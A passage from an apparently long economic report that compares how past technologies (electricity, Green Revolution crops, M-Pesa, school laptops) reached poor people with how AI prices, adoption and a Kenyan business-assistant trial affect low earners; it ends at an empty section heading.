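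City Journal's reviewer questions how much unions contributed to the rise in British wages after 1840. Only about a tenth of British workers belonged to a union in the early 1890s, after wages had been rising for half a century. This is evidence against unions as the main cause, but not against the vote, which Parliament extended to many more working men in 1867 and 1884. New jobs, heavy investment and wider political rights all arrived within a few decades of one another, so we can't tell from the British record alone which mattered most.

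### Electricity in American and Kenyan villages

Around 1935 only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. The federal government then lent farmers' cooperatives money to build the lines and offered cheap loans for appliances. By 1950 about eight farms in ten had power. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2020) found that farm employment and rural property values rose in the counties that got electricity, and that counties connected early grew faster for decades.

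The best experiment on the subject had a much more disappointing result. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) studied 150 communities in western Kenya that already had a transformer nearby. A connection cost $398, in an area where most people earned less than $1,000 a year. In a randomly chosen half of the communities, the government's electrification agency offered households a lower price for eight weeks.

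| Price of a connection | Households that accepted |
|---|---|
| $398 (no discount) | 1% |
| $284 | 7% |
| $171 | 24% |
| Free | nearly all |

From these choices, the researchers estimated that the average household valued a connection at about $147. Each connection cost about $739 to build, even when the agency connected a whole community at once.

Surveys about 16 and 32 months after connection found almost no change in the families' lives. They used about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly a third of what basic lighting, a television and a fan would need, and spent about $2 a month on electricity while saving about $1 on kerosene. Their assets, consumption, health and children's test scores did not detectably improve. An index of economic outcomes rose by 0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06, which rules out a large average gain but not a small one. The surveys also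 found a moderate effect on total hours worked and higher life satisfaction, but only the effect on life satisfaction remained significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested.

The experiment may understate what electricity is worth, because poor families often can't raise $171 in eight weeks. When the researchers asked about a hypothetical offer at that price, 58% of households said they would take it, but only 27% said they would if they had to pay within six weeks. Connections also took seven months on average, and the supply was unreliable. Thirty-two months may be too short for children to benefit from studying in the evening.

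Other studies have found much larger effects. In one from the Philippines, families' extra spending matched the cost of extending the grid within a year. Lee and colleagues suspect that such findings are partly due to better-off households getting electricity first. In their own sample, households that already had a connection were richer and used about 70 kilowatt-hours a month. At that level of use, the researchers estimate, a connection is worth more than its $398 price and may be worth more than it costs to build. Electricity probably helps families who can afford appliances, which the American loans helped people buy.

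### The Green Revolution

In the 1960s plant breeders developed short, stiff-stalked wheat and rice that put more of their growth into grain and did not fall over when farmers added fertiliser. Governments and American foundations paid for most of the research. The seeds spread widely in Asia and Latin America over the next two decades.

Evenson and Gollin (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution, 1960 to 2000*, used a model of world food markets to estimate what would have happened without the new crop varieties. In 2000, yields in developing countries would have been about 20–24% lower and crop prices 35–66% higher, and people in those countries would have eaten 13–14% fewer calories. Poor families spend a large part of their income on food, so lower food prices help them most in proportion to their income. These figures depend on the model and can't be checked directly.

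Not all farmers gained from new seeds. Suppose a farmer with irrigated land harvests two tonnes of rice and sells it at $200 a tonne, for $400. New seeds raise the harvest to three tonnes, but other farmers plant them too, and the price falls to $150. The farmer now earns $450, less the cost of extra fertiliser. A neighbour on dry land, where the new seeds do not grow well, still harvests two tonnes and earns only $300. Farmers in much of sub-Saharan Africa were in the neighbour's position for decades, because breeders had few improved seeds for African crops and conditions.

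Small farmers' real incomes in southern India rose by 90% between 1973 and 1994, and landless labourers' by 125%, according to a study cited in the International Food Policy Research Institute's *Green Revolution: Curse or Blessing?* (2002). Early critics of the Green Revolution had expected big landowners to take most of the gains and landless labourers to lose out. The study covered one region, and other things were changing there too. *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1996) found that the new seeds raised the value of primary schooling in India, since educated farmers learned to use them more profitably.

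The Green Revolution seems to have greatly raised national incomes. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, compared 84 countries according to when suitable high-yielding varieties of their main crops became available. They estimate that a ten-year delay would have left income per person in the developing world 17% lower in 2010.

Besides cheap seeds, farmers needed water and fertiliser, and in countries such as India the government subsidised both and guaranteed a minimum price for grain. It also helped that farmers could save part of a wheat or rice harvest and plant it the next year without paying the breeder again. Open-weight models are the nearest equivalent to saved seed in AI, although running one requires a computer.

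### Mobile phones and mobile money

*The Digital Provide* (Jensen 2007) studies sardine fishermen in Kerala, in southern India. Before mobile phones, a boat usually sold its catch at its home beach. If too many boats came in at once, fishermen threw unsold fish away while buyers at a beach a few miles away went home with nothing. Phone companies extended coverage to three stretches of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2001, so Jensen could compare places that had just gained a signal with places that still had none.

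Once fishermen could call ahead, prices at different beaches became nearly equal and the waste, which had been 5–8% of the catch, disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose 8% on average, and consumers paid 4% less. Because the whole market worked better, even boats without phones gained, though less than boats with them.

Later research suggests that Kerala was an unusually good case. Srinivasan and Burrell interviewed fishermen there for *Revisiting the Fishers of Kerala, India* (2013) and found that many did not use phones to compare prices. Fafchamps and Minten, in *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (2012), gave farmers in randomly chosen villages a year of crop prices and weather forecasts by text message. These farmers got no better prices than farmers in the other villages. Knowing about a better market is little help to a farmer who has no cheap way to get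 there or owes money to the local trader. Fish also spoil within hours, so a fisherman needs price information more urgently than someone selling a crop that keeps.

M-Pesa gave poor Kenyans a way to keep money in an account on a basic phone and send it by text message, which many of them badly needed. Before M-Pesa, workers in Nairobi who wanted to help their parents in a village often had to take the cash home themselves or trust a friend or a bus driver with it. When Safaricom, Kenya's dominant phone company, launched the service in 2007, sending money to another user cost 30 shillings, less than half a US dollar. The recipient paid another fee to collect the cash from a local shop.

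*Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014) compared how Kenyan families with and without M-Pesa, a mobile money service, coped with events such as illness or a failed harvest. Families without M-Pesa cut their consumption by 7%, while families with it did not cut theirs, partly because more relatives sent them money. *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) compared areas where many M-Pesa agents opened between 2008 and 2010 with areas where few did. It estimated that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty by 2014 and led about 185,000 women to move into business or retail work.

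Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) dispute these findings in *Is Fin-Tech the New Panacea for Poverty Alleviation and Local Development?*, arguing that the study leaves out failed businesses, rising debt and the profits that go from poor communities to Safaricom's shareholders. Agents may also have opened where incomes were about to rise anyway, although Suri and Jack found no sign of this in the earlier data. The finding about family emergencies is easier to believe than the exact number of households that escaped poverty, because its mechanism is simple and the researchers observed it directly.

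Many of Safaricom's poor customers gained even though the company had little competition, because the alternatives were so slow and risky that its fee was still a bargain. More competition would probably have increased their gains, as in the example of the monthly subscription.

### Computers

Among earlier technologies, computing improved at the pace closest to AI's. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that machines had become at least 1.7 trillion times better than a person calculating by hand. In rich countries, the benefits went mostly to educated people. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, found that computers replaced routine clerical and factory work and made professional work more productive.

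One Laptop per Child tried to bring the benefits directly to poor children. The project designed a sturdy laptop that cost around $200, and governments gave it to pupils in more than 40 countries, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*. In Peru, researchers randomly chose which rural primary schools would get laptops first. After 15 months, the laptops had not improved pupils' results or enrolment.

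The benefits of education may take longer than that to appear, so Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the long run*, followed for ten years 531 Peruvian schools and the students who had attended them. They found no significant effect on academic performance or on whether students finished primary or secondary school or went to university. They found some evidence that children in the laptop schools moved up through the grades more slowly. The children got better at using computers, but their teachers made little use of the laptops in class.

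Computers can help poor pupils when teaching is organised around them. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports on a lottery for places at after-school centres in Delhi, where pupils spent 45 minutes a day on software that adjusted to their level and 45 minutes in a small group with a teaching assistant. After four and a half months, pupils who won places had gained 0.37 standard deviations more in maths and 0.23 more in Hindi than those who did not. The Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* likewise attributes most of the gains from classroom technology to structured programmes with extra teaching time. The Delhi trial could not separate the effect of the software from the effects of the extra hours and the assistant, so it does not prove that better software alone would have helped in Peru.

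### Arriving sooner, used less

Most of these studies look at one technology, often in one country. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) looked for a general pattern in 25 technologies across 132 countries over two centuries. They separated how late a technology reaches a country from how much the country eventually uses it.

Historical records often start too late to show when a technology first arrived in a country, so Comin and Mestieri estimated the date from how its use grew. A new technology usually spreads quickly at first and then more slowly, along a curve with much the same shape in every country. The faster the number of tractors in a country is still growing, for example, the more recently tractors probably arrived. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its estimated arrival.

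The height of the curve measures how intensively a country uses a technology. If telephones reach a country 20 years late but eventually become as common as in the United States, after allowing for the two countries' incomes, its curve is the American one moved 20 years to the right. A country that gets telephones when the United States does, but ends up with only a third of the American rate, has a curve that starts at the same time and levels off much lower. Comin and Mestieri fitted a curve for each technology and country, and compared poor countries with rich ones.

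Comin and Mestieri found that new technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. Late arrival explains a significant part of why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth. In their 2013 working paper, the two patterns together account for 80% of the growth in the income gap since 1820.

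The 80% is a model estimate, not a direct measurement. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since poor countries have few tractors partly because they are poor. Comin and Mestieri adjust for this, but their adjustment is only as good as their assumptions about how income affects use. Their data also describe whole countries, so they can't show whether the poorest people in a country use a technology.

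A technology can reach a place without most people there using it. In the Kenyan villages, every household in the study area lived within 600 metres of a transformer, but about 95% of them had no electricity connection.

### What the cases have in common, and how AI compares

| Technology | Fall in cost | Did the poor gain? | What else it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light in Britain | 3,000-fold over 200 years | Yes, mostly from the 1860s | Cheap lamps, coin meters |
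| Cotton machinery | Spinning time down more than 160-fold in the 1700s | Weavers lost heavily, and average pay rose slowly until the 1830s | Decades of investment, other jobs, possibly votes and unions |
| Electricity in rural Kenya | From $398 to nothing, for some households | Hardly, within 32 months | Appliances, income, reliable supply |
| High-yield crops | Food prices otherwise 35–66% higher | Yes, mainly as buyers of food | Water, fertiliser, public research |
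| M-Pesa | Transfers for under half a dollar | Yes, within a few years | Local agents, relatives with some money |
| Laptops in Peru | Free to pupils | No, even after ten years | Teaching built around them |

Poor people gained most when a technology was cheap to start using and did something they already needed done. British families were already buying candles, and Kenyans were already sending money home. The new crops helped even people who didn't grow them, because they had to buy food anyway. Laptops in schools without trained teachers, and power lines to houses with no appliances, did not solve a problem that families were already paying to solve.

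Falling prices did not guarantee quick access, either. The price of gas light fell for decades, but many poor families could not afford the pipes until there was a new way to pay for them. Someone who already owns a phone can often start using an AI chatbot for free, so in that respect AI is more like M-Pesa than the electricity grid. A chatbot can also explain in ordinary language how to use it, which the laptops in Peru could not do, though a pupil still has to want to learn from it.

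AI is less like the Green Revolution, because food is the largest expense of most poor households, while few of them spend much on legal advice, accounting or software. If AI makes only those things cheaper, poor households will save little. They could gain much more if AI lowers the cost of food, medicine or housing, but those costs also depend on land, labour and materials, which have not become several times cheaper each year.

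The comparison with cotton is the most worrying for workers. Spinners who lost their work could move into weaving, which still needed people. Weavers had no similar trade to move into, and their pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. AI can take on tasks in many occupations at once, so a displaced clerk may find that the obvious next job is changing too. Unlike most weavers, today's clerks can vote, and rich countries have unemployment benefits. But in Allen's account, capital owners took decades to build enough machines for wages to catch up, and workers may have less time than that to adjust to AI.

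Unlike earlier technologies, AI reaches most countries almost as soon as it is invented, because a company can offer a chatbot there on the day it launches. If Comin and Mestieri's pattern continues, AI use in poor countries will differ from that in rich ones mainly in how many people use it, how often and for what.

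## Whether poor people can afford AI and whether they use it

Chatbots become available in poor countries almost as soon as in rich ones, but price may be one limit on how much people there use them. A short question now costs almost nothing to answer, but a long task in which a model works by itself for an hour can cost more than a poor person earns in a day. Cheaper compute also doesn't help people who have no internet connection or who speak a language that the model handles badly.

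### Two prices moving in opposite directions

Some news reports claim that AI gets many times cheaper every year, while others describe companies that can't control their AI bills. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* gives the example of Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. About 5,000 of its engineers had started using a coding agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The agent cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month.

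One kind of report gives the price of a fixed level of AI ability, which is falling, and the other gives the price of using whichever model is best at the time, which is rising.

Gundlach and colleagues measured both between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a standard test by the lowest price any company was charging for those tokens, which they found in archived web pages. The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs).

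To measure the price at fixed ability, they kept only the models that a sensible buyer would choose, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(cost) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time.

The middle term accounts for the fact that better models cost more, so c shows how the cost changes over time for models with the same score. If c is −1.67 a year, for example, the cost falls 5.3-fold a year, because e^1.67 is 5.3. Their results were:

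| Test | Yearly fall in cost at the same score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A number below 1 would mean that the cost rose. The SWE-bench Verified estimate is based on only 13 observations, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of the best models by tracking the cost of whichever model held the record on each test. That cost rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. They explain how it can rise while inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold, but raising the record by one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

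Suppose the best model today costs $1 per task. At these rates, a model just as good will cost 10 to 20 cents in a year, and the new best model will cost $3 to $18. Someone who can spend only 20 cents per task will get today's best performance a year late, when the newest model will cost 15 to 180 times as much as theirs.

How much a small budget limits a user depends on the task. On the AIME mathematics test, 10 cents bought about the same score as $1 had three months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, scores at low budgets had levelled off, and roughly half of the progress was associated with higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues worry that if the cost of the best models keeps rising, only people and organisations with large budgets will be able to use them.

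### How fast the price is falling

The most recent estimate of how fast the price falls at fixed ability is higher than theirs. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this is four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell and 54 times as fast as the price of electricity fell in the century up to 1973.

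In their best-known example, the price fell much faster than their average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents per question. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall. At their average of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

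Other estimates range widely:

| Source | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test at the same score, 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score, since 2023 | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at the same ability, year to August 2026 | About 30-fold |
| Earlier Epoch AI analysis | Price per token at the same score | 9- to 900-fold |

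The third row comes from CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* and the fourth from IMD's summary. The 900-fold figure is the least reliable. Gundlach and colleagues note that the earlier analysis behind it counted the price of each token but not the extra tokens that newer models use. That analysis also began in April 2023, a year before their own data, when prices may have been falling unusually fast. Epoch AI now considers it weak evidence because it omits the extra tokens and because developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

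Tuning could inflate all of these estimates somewhat. Epoch AI explains in its February article on inference costs that small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on standard tests but seem more brittle in general. It also expects that no model below a certain size will be able to carry out long tasks reliably, however well it is trained. Prices could fall more slowly once cheap models approach that size.

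Prices have also fallen much more slowly for basic abilities than for advanced ones. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, the price fell about 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Someone who uses AI to write simple letters will therefore see a smaller price drop, although those letters were already cheap.

Du looked at list prices per token without adjusting for ability. In March 2026, the 318 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models, cost between 1 cent and $150 per million input tokens. The price of cheap models, those under 50 cents, halved every 1.1 years, a fall of about 47% a year. Roodman found that prices at fixed ability fell by about that much every quarter. Part of the difference is that cheap models also improve each year, which list prices don't reflect.

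Du found no steady fall in prices among the most expensive models, partly because the study counted a model as a flagship only if it cost more than $5 per million input tokens. A flagship whose price dropped to $2 would have left the group. Prices from early 2025 are a better sign of what advanced AI has to cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for 55 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI was charging $15 for its own. Du takes this as evidence that much of the premium for reasoning was profit margin, which competition can remove quickly.

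### Running the best models at home

Some people could avoid paying AI companies by running an open-weight model on their own computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that consumer hardware can run models that match the best ones within a year. According to a copy of the underlying analysis on Longterm Wiki, a single top gaming graphics card costing just under $2,500 can run models as good as the world's best were 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests.

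More recent figures for cybersecurity are similar, though they include open-weight models too big for a home computer. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

For someone earning $3 a day, a $2,500 graphics card costs more than two years' income, not counting the rest of the computer or the electricity. If 500 pupils at a school shared one for four years, it would cost $1.25 per pupil per year, and it would keep working when the internet connection failed. But it would need reliable power and someone to set it up and repair it, which schools in poor areas often lack.

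Open-weight models matter to most poor people because many companies can host them and compete on price. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models made up most of the best-value choices at low and medium cost, while closed models scored highest.

### What AI costs someone living on $3 a day

GPT-5.6 Luna answered the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond for $0.0004 each, so a question about a crop disease or a government form should cost no more. At that price, someone living on $3 a day could pay for 7,500 questions with one day's income. Asking ten questions a day for a year would cost $1.46, about half a day's income.

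An agent costs much more because it rereads its notes and earlier work at every step. If it takes 50 steps to research and fill in a complicated application, and reads an average of 100,000 tokens at each step, it reads 5 million tokens in total. At Claude Sonnet 5's price of $2 per million input tokens, that would cost $10. But sellers usually charge about a tenth of the normal price for text that the model has recently processed. If nine tenths of the tokens qualified, the input would cost $1.90. The agent's output would add to that, so $2 is a reasonable estimate for the whole task.

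Cheaper agents exist. Dawan Africa's *AI's two player era ends as model prices collapse* puts the cost of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi at 3 to 5 cents per task, but these models are weaker, and the tasks may be much shorter than the application in the example.

The $3 poverty line also needs an adjustment. It measures purchasing power: a person is at the line if they can buy what $3 would have bought in the United States in 2021. Food and rent cost less in poor countries, so a person can be at the line with far fewer actual dollars. If local prices are a third of American ones, an income of $1 at the market exchange rate is enough. Companies usually sell AI to other businesses at the same dollar price everywhere, so what matters for buying it is the $1. The table shows how much income each purchase would take:

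| Purchase | Cost | Income needed at $3 a day | Income needed at $1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short question, cheap model | $0.0004 | 1/7,500 of a day | 1/2,500 of a day |
| One task, cheap Chinese model | 4 cents | 1/75 of a day | 1/25 of a day |
| One long agent task, Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | Two thirds of a day | 2 days |
| Monthly subscription | $20 | 6.7 days a month | 20 days a month |
| Uber engineer's coding agent, low end | $500 a month | 5.5 months' income | 16 months' income |

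Even the last column may be optimistic. Surveys of poor households count the food they grow and eat as part of what they live on, so a family at $1 a day might have only 50 cents in cash. Inflation since 2021 works in the other direction, putting the line somewhat above $3 in today's money, but that correction is much smaller.

The short question is affordable by any of these measures, and cheap enough to give away. Letting a billion people ask ten such questions a day would cost a company about $1.5 billion a year at Luna's price. Consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on chatbots in 2025, so the industry could probably keep offering basic chatbots for free even without advertising.

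A company could not afford to give every user a long agent task each day, because at $2 a task that would cost $730 a year per user. Free plans will probably keep restricting agents until agents get cheaper. But today's tasks should soon get cheaper. At the 13-fold rate, the same task would cost about 15 cents after a year and just over a cent after two. At the 5-fold rate, it would cost 40 cents and then 8 cents. By then, richer users will probably have moved on to agents that can do longer and more valuable work.

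Subscriptions don't get cheaper in the same way, because sellers keep adding newer models to them. A $20 monthly plan costs the cleaner's household from the first section 2% of its $1,000 monthly income and the shareholder's household 0.4%. The plan also costs more than chatbots are worth to half of American users, who valued them at about $11 a month or less in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

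### Who uses AI

The best international figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of the year, and an earlier report from Microsoft (2026) covers both halves of 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter. Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South:

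| Period | World | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In the second half of 2025, AI adoption rose by 1.8 percentage points in the North and 1.0 in the South. On that measure, adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North, as Microsoft wrote, and Microsoft describes the divide as widening. But the number of users grew by about 8% in both, so the ratio between them stayed about the same, and it has barely changed since. The gap in percentage points can widen even when the ratio does not, as with incomes in rich and poor countries.

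Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gap in points shows how many more people out of every hundred in the North get whatever AI offers. The ratio is a better guide to whether the South is catching up, and so far the South isn't. At the past year's pace of about 3 points, the South would reach the North's present level in about four years, a short delay compared with those for electricity or gas light.

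The figures also imply that most users live in the South. For the world average to be 18.8%, about four fifths of working-age people must live there, which gives the South more than two thirds of all users despite its lower rate. Companies that want more customers therefore have a reason to serve poorer countries, even if each customer there pays little.

National income does not fully explain who uses AI. The United States had an AI usage rate of 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, ranking 21st in the world, while Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50%. Japan, a rich country where nearly everyone is online, was at 24.7%. The rate was 64.3% in Singapore and above 70% in the United Arab Emirates.

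Microsoft bases the estimates on anonymous data from its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. The estimates are probably least accurate where most people go online only by phone, because Microsoft has less data on what they do. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. An error that stays the same from quarter to quarter would distort the levels more than the trend.

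The average for the Global South also combines countries as different as Brazil and Malawi, so it can rise without any change in the poorest countries. A national figure doesn't show which people use AI. If 10% of adults in a poor country use it, they could all be graduates in the capital, and poor farmers would have gained nothing directly. To find out who the users are, researchers would need to ask people about their income and schooling as well as their use of AI.

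### How much people use it

Microsoft counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as someone who uses AI all day. The gap in how much people use AI is probably far larger than the gap in how many use it at all, as Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies.

American evidence shows how wide the gap between light and heavy users can be. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing rapidly among both consumers and firms, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled. The value of AI use is growing much faster among the heaviest users. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every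 month.

An Uber engineer whose agent costs $500 a month uses about 4,000 times as much AI by value as someone in a poor country who asks a free chatbot ten questions a day. At Luna's price, those questions cost the chatbot company 12 cents a month. The engineer may not benefit 4,000 times as much, since the first few questions may be the most useful and much of the engineer's bill may go on work of little value. But Microsoft counts both as users, and a count of users would miss this kind of divide.

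### What else keeps people from using it

The share of a country's people who use AI is the share who are online multiplied by the share of internet users who use AI. Suppose 30% of people in one country are online and 40% of them use AI, while in another country 95% are online and 30% of them use AI. Then 12% of people in the first country use AI, compared with 28.5% in the second, even though internet users in the first are more likely to use it. Even if AI were free and excellent, the first country's rate could not rise above 30% until more people got online.

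Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that more than 1.2 billion people had tried AI tools in less than three years, but that use in the Global North was roughly double that in the Global South. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, poor connectivity, and a lack of data, skills and good management among the obstacles in developing countries. Lower AI prices would not remove these obstacles. Households also have to pay for a phone and the power to charge it, and those costs may not fall.

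Even people with internet access may struggle to use AI, because mobile data can be expensive. A 300-word text answer takes up about two kilobytes, less than a small photo, though the app itself uses more data. Speech and images need far more than text, which is a problem for people who can't read well, because they would benefit most from talking to a model or showing it a photo.

Language is a separate obstacle. Models learn mainly from written text, and far more of it exists in English than in most African languages. Microsoft (2026) reports that better AI abilities in Asian languages helped speed up adoption in Asia in early 2026, when South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest gains. A lack of money or internet access can't explain why Japan's adoption rate was only 22.5% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 31.3% in the United States. Japan's rate rose by about a tenth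 in the next quarter, the largest relative gain of any country.

This does not prove that language was the cause, since Japanese companies may have started using AI at the same time for other reasons. But if AI's imperfect Japanese put off some users, despite the enormous amount of text published in Japan, the problem is probably worse for speakers of Hausa or Quechua. They may also pay more. Models often split text in less common languages into more tokens per word, so a question that takes 100 tokens in English might take 300 in another language and cost three times as much. The difference would be negligible at Luna's prices, but it could matter on a $2 agent task.

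The World Bank recommends "small AI", its term for affordable models that developers adapt to local languages and particular jobs. The Bank thinks developing countries would gain more from these than from building frontier models. The advice fits the price data, since most simple tasks don't need the best model. Small AI would help a small firm less if the firm competes with foreign companies that use stronger AI.

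In July 2026, a United Nations panel warned that the uneven spread of AI could worsen global inequality and proposed a shared framework for developing AI responsibly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). Whether AI's spread worsens inequality will depend on how many people use it and how much they gain from it.

### How to tell whether paid plans create a lasting divide

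If free users always get the same AI as paying users, but a few months later, then paying only gets people earlier access. The delay would matter mainly when people compete with each other, for example for a job.

The most useful measurement would be how long the free versions of the main chatbots take to match an earlier score by the paid versions, which researchers could track by giving both the same tasks every month. The tasks would need to include long ones as well as short questions, because free plans restrict agents and a cheap model can catch up on short tasks while falling further behind on long ones. A stable delay of 6 to 12 months would suggest that people who pay mostly get the same abilities sooner. If the delay grew to several years, or if free users could never run the longer tasks, the divide would last.

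Counting subscribers by household income would show who has only limited access to AI. Following the same people for several years would be better still, because it would show whether the gap lasts. The early gap would be temporary if poor users started on free plans and later paid, or later found that free plans did all they needed. It would persist if the same households stayed on limited plans while richer ones spent more every year. Epoch AI's new ChatGPT Usage explorer, which Stewart says draws on data about millions of messages, could help if researchers linked data of that kind to users' incomes.

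An experiment could separate price from the other barriers. Researchers could offer households in a poor country the same subscription at a randomly assigned price of $20, $10, $5 or nothing, much as Lee and colleagues did with electricity connections in Kenya. If most people signed up at $5 but few at $20, price would be the obstacle, and either falling costs or a subsidy could remove it. If few used the plan even when it was free, governments would do better to spend money on connections, local languages or training. Following the households for a few years would also show whether those with the paid plan pulled ahead of those without it.

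## What low earners gain when they use AI

A farmer can ask a free chatbot what is eating her maize, but the answer is not much use if she can't afford the pesticide. Economists use the term "complementary inputs" for the other things someone needs to benefit from a technology. For AI, these include a phone and electricity, and often money, customers, a teacher's time or the judgement to tell good advice from bad.

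The best way to measure what people gain from AI is a randomised trial, in which researchers give AI to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with people who did not get it. Researchers have run such trials with business owners, pupils and clinic staff in Africa. Some groups gained a lot and others gained nothing measurable. In the best-known trial, people who were already struggling ended up worse off.

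### Business advice in Kenya

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements. About half got free, unlimited use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which nearly everyone in Kenya uses. The assistant usually answered a question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners got a business training guide, which hardly any of them seem to have used.

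Over the next two months the researchers surveyed the owners four times about their sales and profits and combined the answers into one index. They measured the index's changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results normally vary between businesses.

| Owners | Effect of the assistant | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in sales or profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | None detectable |
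| Doing better than the median before the trial | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% higher |
| Doing worse than the median before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% lower |

The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, estimates the loss at nearly 10%, which would be about $4 a month for an owner who made $40.

The loss is better established than the gain, because the interval for the stronger businesses includes zero. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, and the researchers had announced in advance that they would compare them, so they are unlikely to have found it just by trying many ways of splitting the sample. The effect did not vary with the owner's gender or earlier use of ChatGPT.

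Otis and colleagues read the conversations to find out why the same assistant had opposite effects on the two groups. Both groups asked about the same number of questions, on similar topics, and got similar advice. A computer model trained to guess an owner's group from their questions was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Words from the assistant's replies turned up in both groups' later descriptions of what they had changed, so the struggling owners did not ignore the advice.

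Struggling and stronger owners followed different suggestions. When describing recent changes, about 51% of struggling owners with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 39% of those without it. Stronger owners more often found ideas that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe or finding another source of power during blackouts.

Cutting prices can easily reduce profit. Suppose a kiosk sells 100 items a month for $1 each, and each item costs it 80 cents, so it makes $20. If the owner cuts the price to 95 cents, the kiosk has to sell a third more items to make the same profit.

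This explanation is less certain than the results in the table, because the researchers looked for it after seeing them. In the first version of the paper, Otis and colleagues blamed the losses on struggling owners asking for help with harder tasks, but they dropped that explanation in the revised version. The owners were also far from the poorest people in Kenya. The median owner was 26 and had a college degree. A market trader who left school at 12 might find it even harder to choose among the suggestions.

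### Whether a better model would help

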